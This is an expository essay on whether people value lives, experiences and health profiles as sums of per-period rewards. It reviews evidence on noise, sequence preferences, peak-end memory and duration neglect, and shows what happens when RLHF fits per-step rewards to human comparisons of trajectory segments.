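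Averaging can hide a violation of additivity but can't create one, because the average of several sums is also a sum. It can, however, create a violation of constant discounting. If one person has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and another 0.9, their average weights for successive years are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, so the average weights imply a falling discount rate, although each person's rate is constant.

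In *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018) measured how 104 students valued additional years of life. Median utility was close to linear, as risk neutrality requires. But for gains in full health, they classified 55 students as having diminishing returns to extra years, 49 as having increasing returns, and none as having linear utility.

Much of the variation in this case may be noise. The researchers repeated the measurement for four states of health, and 75% of the students changed class at least once. If the classes had been assigned at random each time, about 87% would have. Lipman and colleagues say that they cannot rule out imprecise preferences as the cause.

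### Asking the same question again

Repeating questions is the best way to separate noise from real differences. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gives an example in which 100 people choose between A and B twice, with other questions in between. Each time, 75 choose A. Of the 100 people, 65 choose A both times, 15 choose B both times and 20 switch.

If everyone preferred A and made a mistake 25% of the time, about 38 people would switch and only 6 would choose B twice. The actual choices suggest that people make fewer mistakes and that some really do prefer B. If the error rate e is the same for everyone, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.20, so e is about 0.11. Then about 82% prefer A and 18% prefer B.

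Applying this method to Spencer's coin flips would show clearly whether the 29 people were indifferent or had real preferences. If all of them were indifferent and chose at random, about half would switch when asked again. If they had real preferences and made a mistake 10% of the time, only about 18% would switch.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a related result for choices between two options. It subtracts the probability that one person disagrees with themselves when asked twice from the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree. The difference is zero if all disagreement is noise, and grows with the lasting differences between people. In Birnbaum's example it is 0.375 − 0.20 = 0.175.

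Testing additivity this way requires repeating both parts of a test and checking whether the same people deviate in the same direction again. Bleichrodt and Filko repeated only one part of each of two tests, so their data cannot show whether people do.

Rohde and Yu (2022) come closer in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, though with money instead of health. They offered 251 students two payments on different dates, each equally likely to be €5 or €10. The two amounts could be matching, opposite (one of each) or independent. If people add up the values of the two payments, all three arrangements are equally good. On average, students valued opposite payments about 6% to 8% more than matching ones, so even the average violated additivity.

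The comparison of independent with matching payments is more like the health studies because its average difference is close to zero. Between 31% and 38% of students valued the independent payments more, 21% to 27% valued the matching ones more, and the rest valued both equally.

Rohde and Yu asked these questions for three pairs of dates, so we can check how stable each student's attitude was. They could not classify 57 of the 251 students (23%), because no attitude appeared more than once in those students' answers. If every student had drawn an attitude at random each time, in the proportions observed, about 21% would have been unclassifiable. So this comparison gives no sign that the differences between students were lasting, although missing answers may account for some of the 57. When the questions compared opposite with independent payments, 40 students could not be classified, which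 suggests some stability.

Asking participants some questions twice need not take much time. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset of people's preferences about how robots should act, every participant answers 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice.

Noise in individual answers also may not cancel out in the average. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent people from a set of harm ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent answers can therefore push the average in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistent answers are not always valid, since people may consistently interpret a question in a way the researcher did not intend.

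### Using a pooled reward to act for one person

Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. One leads to two good periods or two bad ones, each with a 50% chance, and is worth 1.1 to both Anna and Ben. The other guarantees exactly one good period, which is worth 1.2 to Anna and 1.0 to Ben. A reward fitted to their average gives both treatments a value of 1.1, so a tiny difference can decide between them. If the guaranteed treatment has a side effect that lowers its value by 0.01, the agent chooses the gamble for Anna, which is worth 0.09 less to her.

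The pooled reward is correct for a health service that must give everyone the same treatment and wants to maximize average utility. Without the side effect, both treatments are worth 1.1 on average. But if Anna and Ben each got the treatment they prefer, the average would be 1.15.

The same problem arises if developers fit a reward to choices. In a group with equal numbers of Annas and Bens, half choose each treatment, so a standard model assigns the two treatments equal rewards. It would do the same if everyone were indifferent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard model assumes everyone giving feedback shares the same underlying preferences, and raises the question of whether the goal should instead be the utility of a subgroup or of each person.

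Pooling people's choices can give the wrong average. Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024), in *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, analyzed choices between health states by 1,229 people in the United States. When their model gave everyone the same discount rate and the same sensitivity to differences in value, the estimated value of the worst state was −0.545. When both could vary between people, the estimate was −0.191. The researchers caution that their estimation method can be biased in models of this kind.

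*Not all respondents use a multiplicative utility function in choice experiments* found a correction in the opposite direction. In two Australian surveys, 76% and 71% of respondents made choices that fitted a formula that adds the value of health to the value of length of life instead of multiplying them. Under this formula, an extra year is worth as much in severe pain as in full health, which contradicts the QALY model. In the survey that used the EQ-5D, the worst health state was worth −0.79 for the whole sample but −1.40 for respondents who seemed to multiply the two values.

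One response is to rescale and shift a pooled reward for each person, because some people use more of the rating scale than others or give higher scores in general. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this for 1,394 people who rated the answers of language models. The adjustment reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.58%. But a rescaled and shifted sum is still a sum, so this adjustment could not give Anna and Ben the treatments they prefer.

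For that, the agent would need an estimate of each person's cross-difference. The statistical idea that Raj uses could help here too, because it gives less weight to a person's own answers when they are noisy:

weight = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose true cross-differences average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a single measurement has an error with the same standard deviation. The weight on the measurement is then one half, so if Ben measures +0.2, the best estimate of his true cross-difference is +0.1. If four independent measurements average +0.2, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate to +0.16.

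## Improving sequences, peaks and endings, and whether they are values or mistakes

An agent that estimates Ben's cross-difference at +0.16 still has to decide whether to act on that estimate. If Ben really cares about being healthy throughout his life, a plain sum will lead to the wrong treatment. If the estimate comes from how he remembers things or how the interviewer phrased the question, acting on it could make him worse off.

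In health studies, researchers can rarely tell these cases apart, because most participants evaluate lives they have not lived. Psychologists have studied shorter experiences, such as dinners, weekends and minutes of pain, where they can compare what people choose in advance, what they feel at the time and how they judge the experience afterwards.

### Choosing between sequences in advance

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Most (86%) preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these, 80% would rather have the French dinner in one month than in two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57% put the French dinner second.

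No weighting of the two dates fits both answers, because wanting the French dinner sooner puts more weight on the first date and saving it for last puts more on the second. At least 37% of these students must have given both answers.

The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with a dinner at home. Most people eat at home most evenings, so mentioning it hardly changes what will happen and mainly reminds them that they are choosing between whole sequences. At least one of the two answers therefore can't reflect a stable preference over trajectories. It isn't obvious which one, because the question about a single dinner leaves out part of the trajectory.

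Timing also mattered when 48 visitors to a Chicago museum scheduled one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the visits were on two consecutive weekends, 90% put the aunt first. When the visits were 26 weeks apart, 52% did. When both visits were about half a year away but on consecutive weekends, 83% did. If every weekend counted more than the one before, people would put the aunt first however far apart the visits were. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people treat events as a sequence mainly when the events are close together.

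A preference for improvement is compatible with a sum that gives later periods more weight, as it was for health profiles. The answers to another of their questions are harder to reconcile with a sum. They asked 51 museum visitors about five Saturday nights, with one fancy French dinner and the rest at home. 88% preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday to having it on the first. When the researchers added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both options, 51% preferred the French dinner on the first.

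At least 39% of the visitors must have reversed their choice because of a Saturday that was the same in both options. This violates preferential independence, so no sum of rewards can describe their choices, even if each Saturday has its own reward function. They seem to like spreading good dinners out.

How far apart people spread pleasant events depends on how the question is framed. When 101 visitors scheduled two free dinners, the median delay before the second was 8 weeks without a deadline, 12 weeks with a deadline of four months and 26 weeks with a deadline of two years. A deadline only takes options away, so it should not make anyone wait longer. People probably spread the dinners over whatever period they have in mind when they answer. This makes it hard to treat spreading as a fixed value, because the same schedule looks better or worse to people depending on an interval that has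 no effect on the dinners.

### A formula for improvement and spreading

Loewenstein and Prelec propose a formula with two parameters:

value = sum of u(t) + β × sum of d(t) + σ × sum of |d(t)|

Here u(t) is the utility of period t, and d(t) is the utility a person would have received by the end of period t if the total had been spread evenly, minus what they have actually received by then. d(t) is positive when the remaining periods are better on average than the past ones. A positive β means the person prefers sequences that improve, and a negative σ means they prefer utility to be spread evenly.

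With two periods, d(1) is (u₂ − u₁)/2 and d(2) is 0, so the formula becomes

value = (1 − β/2) × u₁ + (1 + β/2) × u₂ + (σ/2) × |u₂ − u₁|

The preference for improvement only changes the weights, so the value is still a weighted sum of per-period rewards. The last term depends on both periods together, so it can't be split into a separate reward for each period.

To estimate the parameters, the researchers asked 52 visitors to rate 30 orderings of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. β was positive for 77% of the visitors and σ was negative for 67%. With the utilities of the weekends fixed in advance, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with a person's ratings. The average was 0.38 for a sum with a constant discount factor, and 0.08 if that sum could not give later weekends more weight than earlier ones.

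This comparison is a slightly unfair test of summing, since a sum could give each weekend its own weight. But Loewenstein and Prelec's published average ratings allow a more direct check. The columns in the table differ only in the order of the first two weekends.

| Last three weekends | First two: boring, moderate | First two: moderate, boring |
|---|---|---|
| Boring, moderate, very enjoyable | 6.81 | 5.60 |
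| Moderate, boring, very enjoyable | 6.08 | 7.32 |

The difference between the columns changes sign from one row to the other. If people rated sequences by a sum, it would be the same in both rows. Uneven use of the rating scale could change the size of the difference but would be unlikely to reverse its sign.

These ratings are also a problem for the two-parameter formula, which implies that the best order for the first two weekends does not depend on the order of the last three, as long as the set of weekends stays the same. The four sequences with the highest ratings all alternate between boring and better weekends, and all four were rated above the steadily improving one (6.11). People apparently care about which weekends are next to each other, and the researchers acknowledge that their formula misses some of this.

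In a second study, 57 visitors rated sequences with either few or many enjoyable weekends. Changing one shared weekend from boring to very enjoyable significantly altered how the sequences ranked against one another for four of the five positions. Of 36 differences in rank, 29 went in the direction predicted by a preference for spreading out enjoyable weekends.

The effect is sometimes too small to change a decision. Suppose a dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. With the average estimates from the first study (β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13), having the French dinner on the third Saturday is better by 0.66 without the lobster dinner and by 0.40 with it. A sum with the right weights would still pick the right schedule for this average person, but it would get the margin wrong.

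### Correlation aversion

Someone is *correlation averse* if they dislike gambles in which good periods are paired with other good periods and bad periods with other bad ones, which means their cross-difference is negative.

On average, the students in Rohde and Yu's experiment were correlation averse, preferring opposite payments to matching ones, but this may not tell us much about how they value experiences. Matching payments add up to either €10 or €20, while opposite payments always add up to €15. Students can save money, so perhaps they only care about the total. If their utility is the logarithm of the total, the matching payments are worth as much as a certain √(10 × 20) = €14.14, which is 6% less than €15 and close to the gap that Rohde and Yu found. That would be a lot of caution about a small amount of money, but it would have nothing to do with when the good and bad periods happen.

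In health, the sign is unclear, because Spencer's two tests gave no consistent answer.

Correlation aversion and a taste for spreading are easy to confuse, but they can push the cross-difference in opposite directions. If a good period is worth 1 and a bad one 0 in the two-period formula above, and if the formula also gives the right utilities for gambles, which nobody has tested, then the cross-difference is −σ. This is positive for someone who dislikes unevenness, because two good periods and two bad ones are both even. A person who dislikes both risk and unevenness could therefore have a cross-difference near zero, and a coin-flip test would wrongly suggest that they value lives by a sum.

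Another difference is that a correlation-averse person, such as the cautious person with the square-root utility, can still rank guaranteed trajectories by a sum, while the visitors who moved their French dinner because of the lobster cannot.

### How people remember pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial started the same way but added 30 seconds during which the water slowly warmed to about 15°C. The students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, discomfort was almost the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3). It fell by 2.7 on average over the rest of the long trial, but the water was still distinctly unpleasant.

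The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a replication without the dial. The choice depended on how much the ending had improved. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

Most of the students also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. If every second of discomfort counts against a trial, this can't be right, because the long trial contains all the discomfort of the short one plus more. This holds for any positive weights on the seconds and any way of scaling discomfort. A sum can fit a preference for improving dinners if the weights are unusual, so the cold-water result is much stronger evidence against a sum as a description of these choices.

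A per-step reward could reproduce the choice if it penalized taking the hand out of colder water, but it is hard to see why anyone would care about that. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

The proposed explanation is the *peak-end rule*: people judge a past experience by averaging its most intense moment and its last one. This would also explain *duration neglect*, the finding that the length of an experience hardly affects how people judge it afterwards. In a study by Varey and Kahneman, participants read the discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the second of these two series to be much less unpleasant than the first:

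| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgments, and duration for only another 3%. These participants read the numbers and did not live through the pain, so bad memory cannot be the whole explanation. The peak-end rule is also not the only formula that fits this pair, because adding the milder period also lowers the plain average.

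In a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak-end effect is large, holds under all the conditions they examined, and is stronger than the effects of duration, the beginning and the trend. However, intense moments and endings also raise the average, so someone who averaged every moment would show some peak-end effect too. For ordinary days, Neubauer and colleagues (2020) found in *How was your day?* that people's evening ratings agreed fairly closely with the average of their ratings during the day. Negative feelings at their peak or late in the day had only a small extra influence on the evening ratings.

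Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use the effect. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which hurts less than the rest of the procedure. Patients in the second group reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). About 53% of them later returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

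The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people prefer more pain to less, because the patients with better memories of the procedure did not clearly suffer more in total. The modified procedure took slightly longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), but the average pain during it was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying these averages gives about 97 pain-minutes for the modified procedure and 99 for the unmodified one.

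The trial does support duration neglect. The correlation between how long the procedure took and how unpleasant patients remembered it to be was 0.10. Average pain had a correlation of 0.56 with remembered unpleasantness, higher than peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33) alone. Patients' memories here look at least as much like an average as like a combination of peak and end. Neither of these grows just because a procedure lasts longer, so a sum is a poor description of the memories.

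### When duration matters

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, suspected that people seem to neglect duration partly because of how they are asked. People asked how painful a colonoscopy was normally describe the worst moment, just as they describe a hot holiday by its temperature and not by its length. In four parallel studies with different response formats, participants paid more attention to duration when the format relied less on such conventions and on comparisons with other experiences. Duration clearly affected how much money people said they would want for going through the pain.

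*Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000) lays out Kahneman's disagreement with Ariely and Loewenstein. Kahneman points to an experiment in which 96 people ranked film clips of different lengths. For the unpleasant clips, they were told to minimize the overall unpleasantness of a future videotape, and they still ignored duration. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that participants may have expected the researchers to decide how long each clip would be. Kahneman objects in turn that showing the same person many different durations, as Ariely and Loewenstein did, draws attention to duration in a way that everyday life does not.

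All three agree that people take duration into account when it is an explicit part of a choice, such as one between a five-day first-class cruise and a two-week tourist-class cruise. So duration neglect is mostly a finding about judgments of past experiences. It doesn't show that people choosing between ten and thirty years in a state of health would ignore the difference.

Ariely and Loewenstein also argue that leaving duration out of a memory is often sensible. If I remember how unpleasant a dentist's drill is, I can estimate how bad the next appointment will be from how long it will take. If I remembered the total unpleasantness instead, I would first need to divide it by the length of the last appointment. In their view, leaving duration out leads to bad choices only if people neither know nor control how long the next experience will last and the length of the last one is a good guide.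 They think this combination is rare.

That is a good defense of duration-free memories, but it doesn't justify the choice in the cold-water experiment. The students were choosing which trial to repeat exactly, so each would last as long as it had the first time. More than half of them also knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that information.

### Choices, feelings and memories can disagree

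The cold-water experiment shows how much the answer depends on what researchers measure.

| What we go by | Better trial |
|---|---|
| Discomfort at the time, added up | Short |
| Memory of overall discomfort | Long, for most students |
| Choice after both trials | Long, for most students |
| Choice after 60 seconds between warming water and a dry towel | Short, according to Kahneman and colleagues, who did not test it |

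Ratings made at the time supply numbers, but adding them up is a further assumption. Choices made in advance are also a problem, because people may not stick to them. Loewenstein and Prelec warn that someone who plans to save the best for last can give in to temptation along the way. Such a person would seem patient judging by the plan but impatient judging by the behavior.

Doctors face a version of this conflict. Kahneman and colleagues think that few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most patients who had tried both procedures would choose the longer one again. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

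Part of the conflict disappears if we also count the consequences of memories. In the colonoscopy trial, only 45% of patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of several unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the best. Screening can prevent deaths from cancer, so if an extra minute of mild discomfort makes a patient return, the sum over the patient's whole life may well be higher with that minute than without it, even if nobody values good endings for their own sake.

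A bias toward peaks can arise in a system whose goal is a sum of rewards. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the return of two ten-step paths. One path had a reward of 2 at every step. The other had a reward of 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the remaining steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the other 12.81. Under some settings of the learning algorithm, the network gave the path with the peak a higher estimate, and a different training method removed the error. The researchers suggest that people's peak-end judgments may have a similar cause. One toy environment is weak evidence for that, but it shows why a judgment that overweights peaks doesn't prove that the underlying goal overweights them too.

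### Axioms for adding up feelings

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, ask when an impartial observer should value an episode by adding up how it feels from moment to moment. They assume three things:

- Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to an episode makes no difference.
- Making a moment feel better never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that is better on its own makes the whole episode better.

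They prove that the value of an episode is then the integral over time of some function of momentary feeling. This function is 0 for a neutral feeling and never decreases as feelings improve.

The peak-end rule violates the first condition, since adding a painless moment to the pain ratings 2, 5, 8 halves the score from 8 to 4. The same condition also rules out discounting and any extra weight for later periods. Under this condition, adding a neutral hour before or after a good hour doesn't change its value, so the two orders must be equally good.

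The conditions are less restrictive than they sound, because they apply to feelings rather than the events that cause them. Someone who has just had a large meal will enjoy a second one less, and the feeling during the second meal already reflects that. Loewenstein and Prelec think that people like improving sequences partly because they look forward to good events, dread bad ones and get used to whatever they have. If so, an improving sequence may contain more good feeling than the same events in another order. A sum over feelings can then be right even if a sum over dinners, temperatures or states of health is wrong.

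Researchers could test this by recording people's feelings before, during and after improving and declining sequences. If the improving sequences had higher totals, preferring them would not be evidence against the axioms. If the totals were equal and people still preferred improvement after seeing the totals, they would care about something besides total feeling. But the axioms are about what is good for people, so a defender could still answer that these people are wrong, though no experiment can show that only feelings count.

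The theorem also leaves to judgment questions such as whether ten minutes at a discomfort of 4 are worse than four minutes at 8, because the answers depend on the unknown function. The cold-water case avoids this difficulty because the longer trial contains the shorter one.

### Whether times are separable

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome writes about goodness rather than preferences. He examines whether times are *separable*, meaning that what happens at one time contributes to overall value independently of what happens at other times. Suppose one person lives for 80 years or, alternatively, two people live for 40 years each, one after the other, all at the same level of well-being. In both cases, exactly one person is alive at any time, and equally well off, so if times are separable, the two cases are equally good. Broome rejects separability because it cannot account for the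 value of a long life.

This is a serious objection to adding up well-being date by date across a population. It also applies to a health service that counts only QALYs, which come to the same total in both cases. But it does not show that the periods of a single life interact, because the comparison changes how many people there are. Surveys could show how many people share Broome's view about long lives, but not whether the view is correct.

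Velleman's claim that the relations between events matter does concern a single life. Data on feelings cannot refute it, because his examples keep momentary well-being fixed. Experiments could still weaken the support he draws from common opinion. The museum visitors preferred sequences of weekends that improved over time, even though no story connected the weekends. Many people may like an improving life for the same reason, whatever it is, rather than because later successes redeem earlier struggles.

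Velleman's politician, who wins either an election or the lottery after years of struggle, is a better test because the good and bad periods come in the same order in both versions. If people were indifferent between the two versions, Velleman's view would lose much of its intuitive support. If they preferred the election, a defender of summing could say that they had failed to imagine equal well-being, since winning an election one has worked for usually feels better than winning the lottery. Researchers could check this by asking people how each life would feel at each stage.

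### Whether additivity is a requirement of reason

Bleichrodt and Filko deny that departures from their version of additive independence are biases that need correcting, because people can have good reasons for them.

Someone with a nonzero cross-difference cares how good and bad periods go together, and this does not make their preferences contradictory. It does not lead them to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, as circular preferences can. A defender of summing can reply that "having had some good years" is a separate good with its own reward, but this keeps the sum only by letting the reward depend on the person's history.

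If most of the violations of additive independence in the experiment turned out to be noise, fewer people would need a more complicated formula, but additive independence would still be optional. Evidence about why people depart from a sum would be more useful to this argument than better data. If people dropped their departures once they saw all the consequences side by side, it would be harder to call those departures values.

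Some health economists avoid the issue by treating QALYs as a measure of health that need not match people's preferences. Bleichrodt and Filko answer that better health is desirable, so preferences should at least rise with QALYs. This conclusion follows only if nothing else affects how people rank health profiles. Someone can agree that one profile contains more health and still prefer another because it ends better.

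In *A note on QALYs versus HYEs*, Dolan accepts that limited evidence suggests additivity fails, but denies that this is enough to invalidate QALYs. He argues that it may sometimes be more appropriate to value a health state independently of the states that follow it.

This argument is most convincing when patients, unlike survey respondents, don't know what is coming. A value for the year on its own is then a better guide to what the year is like. The argument is weaker when patients do know, because dread is part of their year. It also doesn't cover earlier states, which can change how a later state feels through relief or habit.

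Researchers could measure how much this matters by asking patients to rate their health repeatedly during an illness, then comparing the ratings of patients in the same state who have different histories or know different things about their prognosis. If the ratings hardly differed, Dolan's case for valuing states separately would be strong. If they differed a lot, the description of each state would have to include the patient's history and knowledge. Neither result would settle whether a bad ending can make earlier years worth less in ways the patient never feels.

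## What happens when per-step rewards are fitted to human comparisons

Reinforcement learning researchers usually show someone two short clips of an agent's behavior and ask which is better, rather than asking for a numerical score. They then fit per-step rewards to many such choices. Each clip is a *segment* of a longer trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its *partial return*. This method assumes additivity, but researchers can use the same kind of choices to test that assumption.

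### How the fitting works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of segments and record which one people prefer.
2. Take a reward function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and add up its rewards within each segment to get the partial returns R(A) and R(B).
3. Turn the difference into a predicted probability: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).
4. Adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

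If the partial returns are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people choose the first segment 73% of the time. Fitting minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made. Here, −ln P is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second. A model that always assigns each choice a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

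The formula is easier to work with in terms of *log-odds*, ln(P / (1 − P)), because the log-odds of preferring A are simply R(A) − R(B). This model is still the default, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents it as the standard framework. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also collects people's reasons for their choices, but still adds up rewards over each clip. Because comparisons don't determine a unique per-step reward, it penalizes rewards that are very large or change a lot over time. This makes the result more stable, but the smoothness comes from the penalty, not from anything people said.

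### What the fit does with choices that are not additive

The procedure always returns a reward function, even if no sum of per-step rewards can describe the choices. For example, suppose an agent presses a red or a blue button in each of two rooms, and the designer wants the two colors to differ. The designer compares all pairs of color combinations, always prefers an acceptable combination to an unacceptable one, and otherwise chooses at random. The best fit then gives red and blue equal rewards within each room, because any extra reward for red in the first room would improve the predictions for some choices and worsen them for equally many others. Even with more data, the model would give each option in every pair a 50% chance of being chosen, although the designer clearly prefers different colors.

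Usually the error is less obvious. Suppose a good second period is worth 2 more than a bad one after a good start, but only 1 more after a bad start. If the person's choices follow the logistic formula, they choose the good second period 88% of the time after a good start and 73% after a bad one. A Markov reward must use the same number for the difference after both starts. If half the comparisons follow a good start and half follow a bad one, the fitted number is 1.42, and the model predicts 81% in both cases. If 90% follow a good start, the number is 1.86. The learned reward therefore depends on which clips the researchers showed, even though the person's preferences are the same.

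### A direct test of partial return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned whether people judge a segment by its partial return, because of examples like this one. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent between them.

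Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. If actions have predictable effects, it is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the best total reward the agent can still get from a state. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. Two steps toward the goal leave it at −3, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave it at −7, and regret is 4. The regret model uses the same logistic formula with negative regret in place of partial return, so it predicts that 98% of choices will favor the first segment.

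To compare the models, the researchers recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of 143 people, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

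The table shows how well each model predicted answers that were not used to fit it. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability the model gave to the actual answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for V(start), partial return and V(end) | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret is clearly better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could answer "same", which no model can predict with a loss below 0.69. The researchers also picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between the models may well be smaller for randomly chosen pairs.

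A second analysis, which does not depend on the overall fit, showed that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people more often preferred the segment that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). There would be no such effect if preferences depended only on partial return.

The difference mattered less for the learned policies. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with about 18 to 90 answers, and both models always did with about 180 or more. These results came only after the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the partial-return model. Without them, its policies were worse than driving at random.

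The extra comparisons were necessary because adding the same constant to every step's reward raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount. Choices between such segments therefore can't show whether a move costs $1 or earns $1. The difference matters in a task that ends at the destination, because a van that earns money with every move should never arrive. The extra comparisons solved this problem by including segments in which the trip ends early.

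### Regret is also a sum

None of this is evidence against additivity. In its general form, which also covers actions with uncertain effects, regret is

regret = sum over steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each term depends only on the current state and action. Someone who judges segments by regret is adding up per-step numbers, just not the rewards.

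The experiment also could not have shown that people's own values are non-additive, because participants learned that their goal was to make money for a delivery company, and the money from a trip is a sum by definition. For most of these answers, the study does rule out that people add up only the money made during the clip.

The distinction largely disappears for complete trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance, the two models make identical predictions, because V(start) is the same for both trajectories and V(end) is 0. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories for a similar reason. However, a choice between two long trajectories gives less information about which step made the difference.

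Confusing the two models can still cause trouble. If people answer by regret but a developer fits partial return, the fitted reward is about 0 for a step toward the goal and about −2 for a step away. An agent that maximizes these rewards may well find the goal on this grid. But the rewards describe the best route rather than what people want, so they become wrong if the goal moves or a wall is added.

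### Adding an estimate of what comes next

The regret model assumes that people know the best way to continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model that relies only on what people believe, even if they are wrong. In this model, called *bootstrapped return*, a person adds up the rewards in the segment and then adds V, their estimate of the total reward that will follow from its last state.

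In one example, an agent on a grid moves away from a treasure, toward the left edge. A person who thinks the grid wraps around approves, because they expect the agent to reappear on the right, next to the treasure. With the regret model, an agent that knows the grid has walls can explain the approval only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. With the bootstrapped model, the agent can attribute the approval to the person's mistaken V and still learn that the person wants the treasure.

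Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation of goals from beliefs holds in general under two assumptions. First, a person prefers a segment exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. Second, some per-step reward function describes the person's preferences over complete, infinitely long trajectories. The second assumption is additivity itself, so the theorem helps to recover the reward function if preferences are additive, but it cannot be used to establish that they are.

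Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid but disagreed about whether it could pass through walls. The method learned the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short segments to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times as many comparisons as Knox and colleagues collected from people. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

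The delivery data do not settle which of the two accounts is closer to the truth. Knox and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each of the three parts, then scaled the weights so that partial return had a weight of 1. On that scale, the value of the last state had a weight of 0.94 and that of the first state −0.53. Regret requires −1 for the first state and bootstrapped return requires 0, so the estimate is about halfway between them. People clearly looked ahead, and they took some account of how good the van's starting position was. These weights assume that participants knew the true values of the states, which the task was designed to make hard.

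*SP3O* (2026) places its model between partial return and regret, arguing that viewers can guess how a segment will continue without knowing everything about the environment. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people can prefer one unfinished piece of a language model's step-by-step reasoning to another before either has earned any reward.

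People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and redesigning the questions so that answers fit whichever preference model the developer plans to use. To the extent that this works, a good fit reflects how people understood the question as well as what they value.

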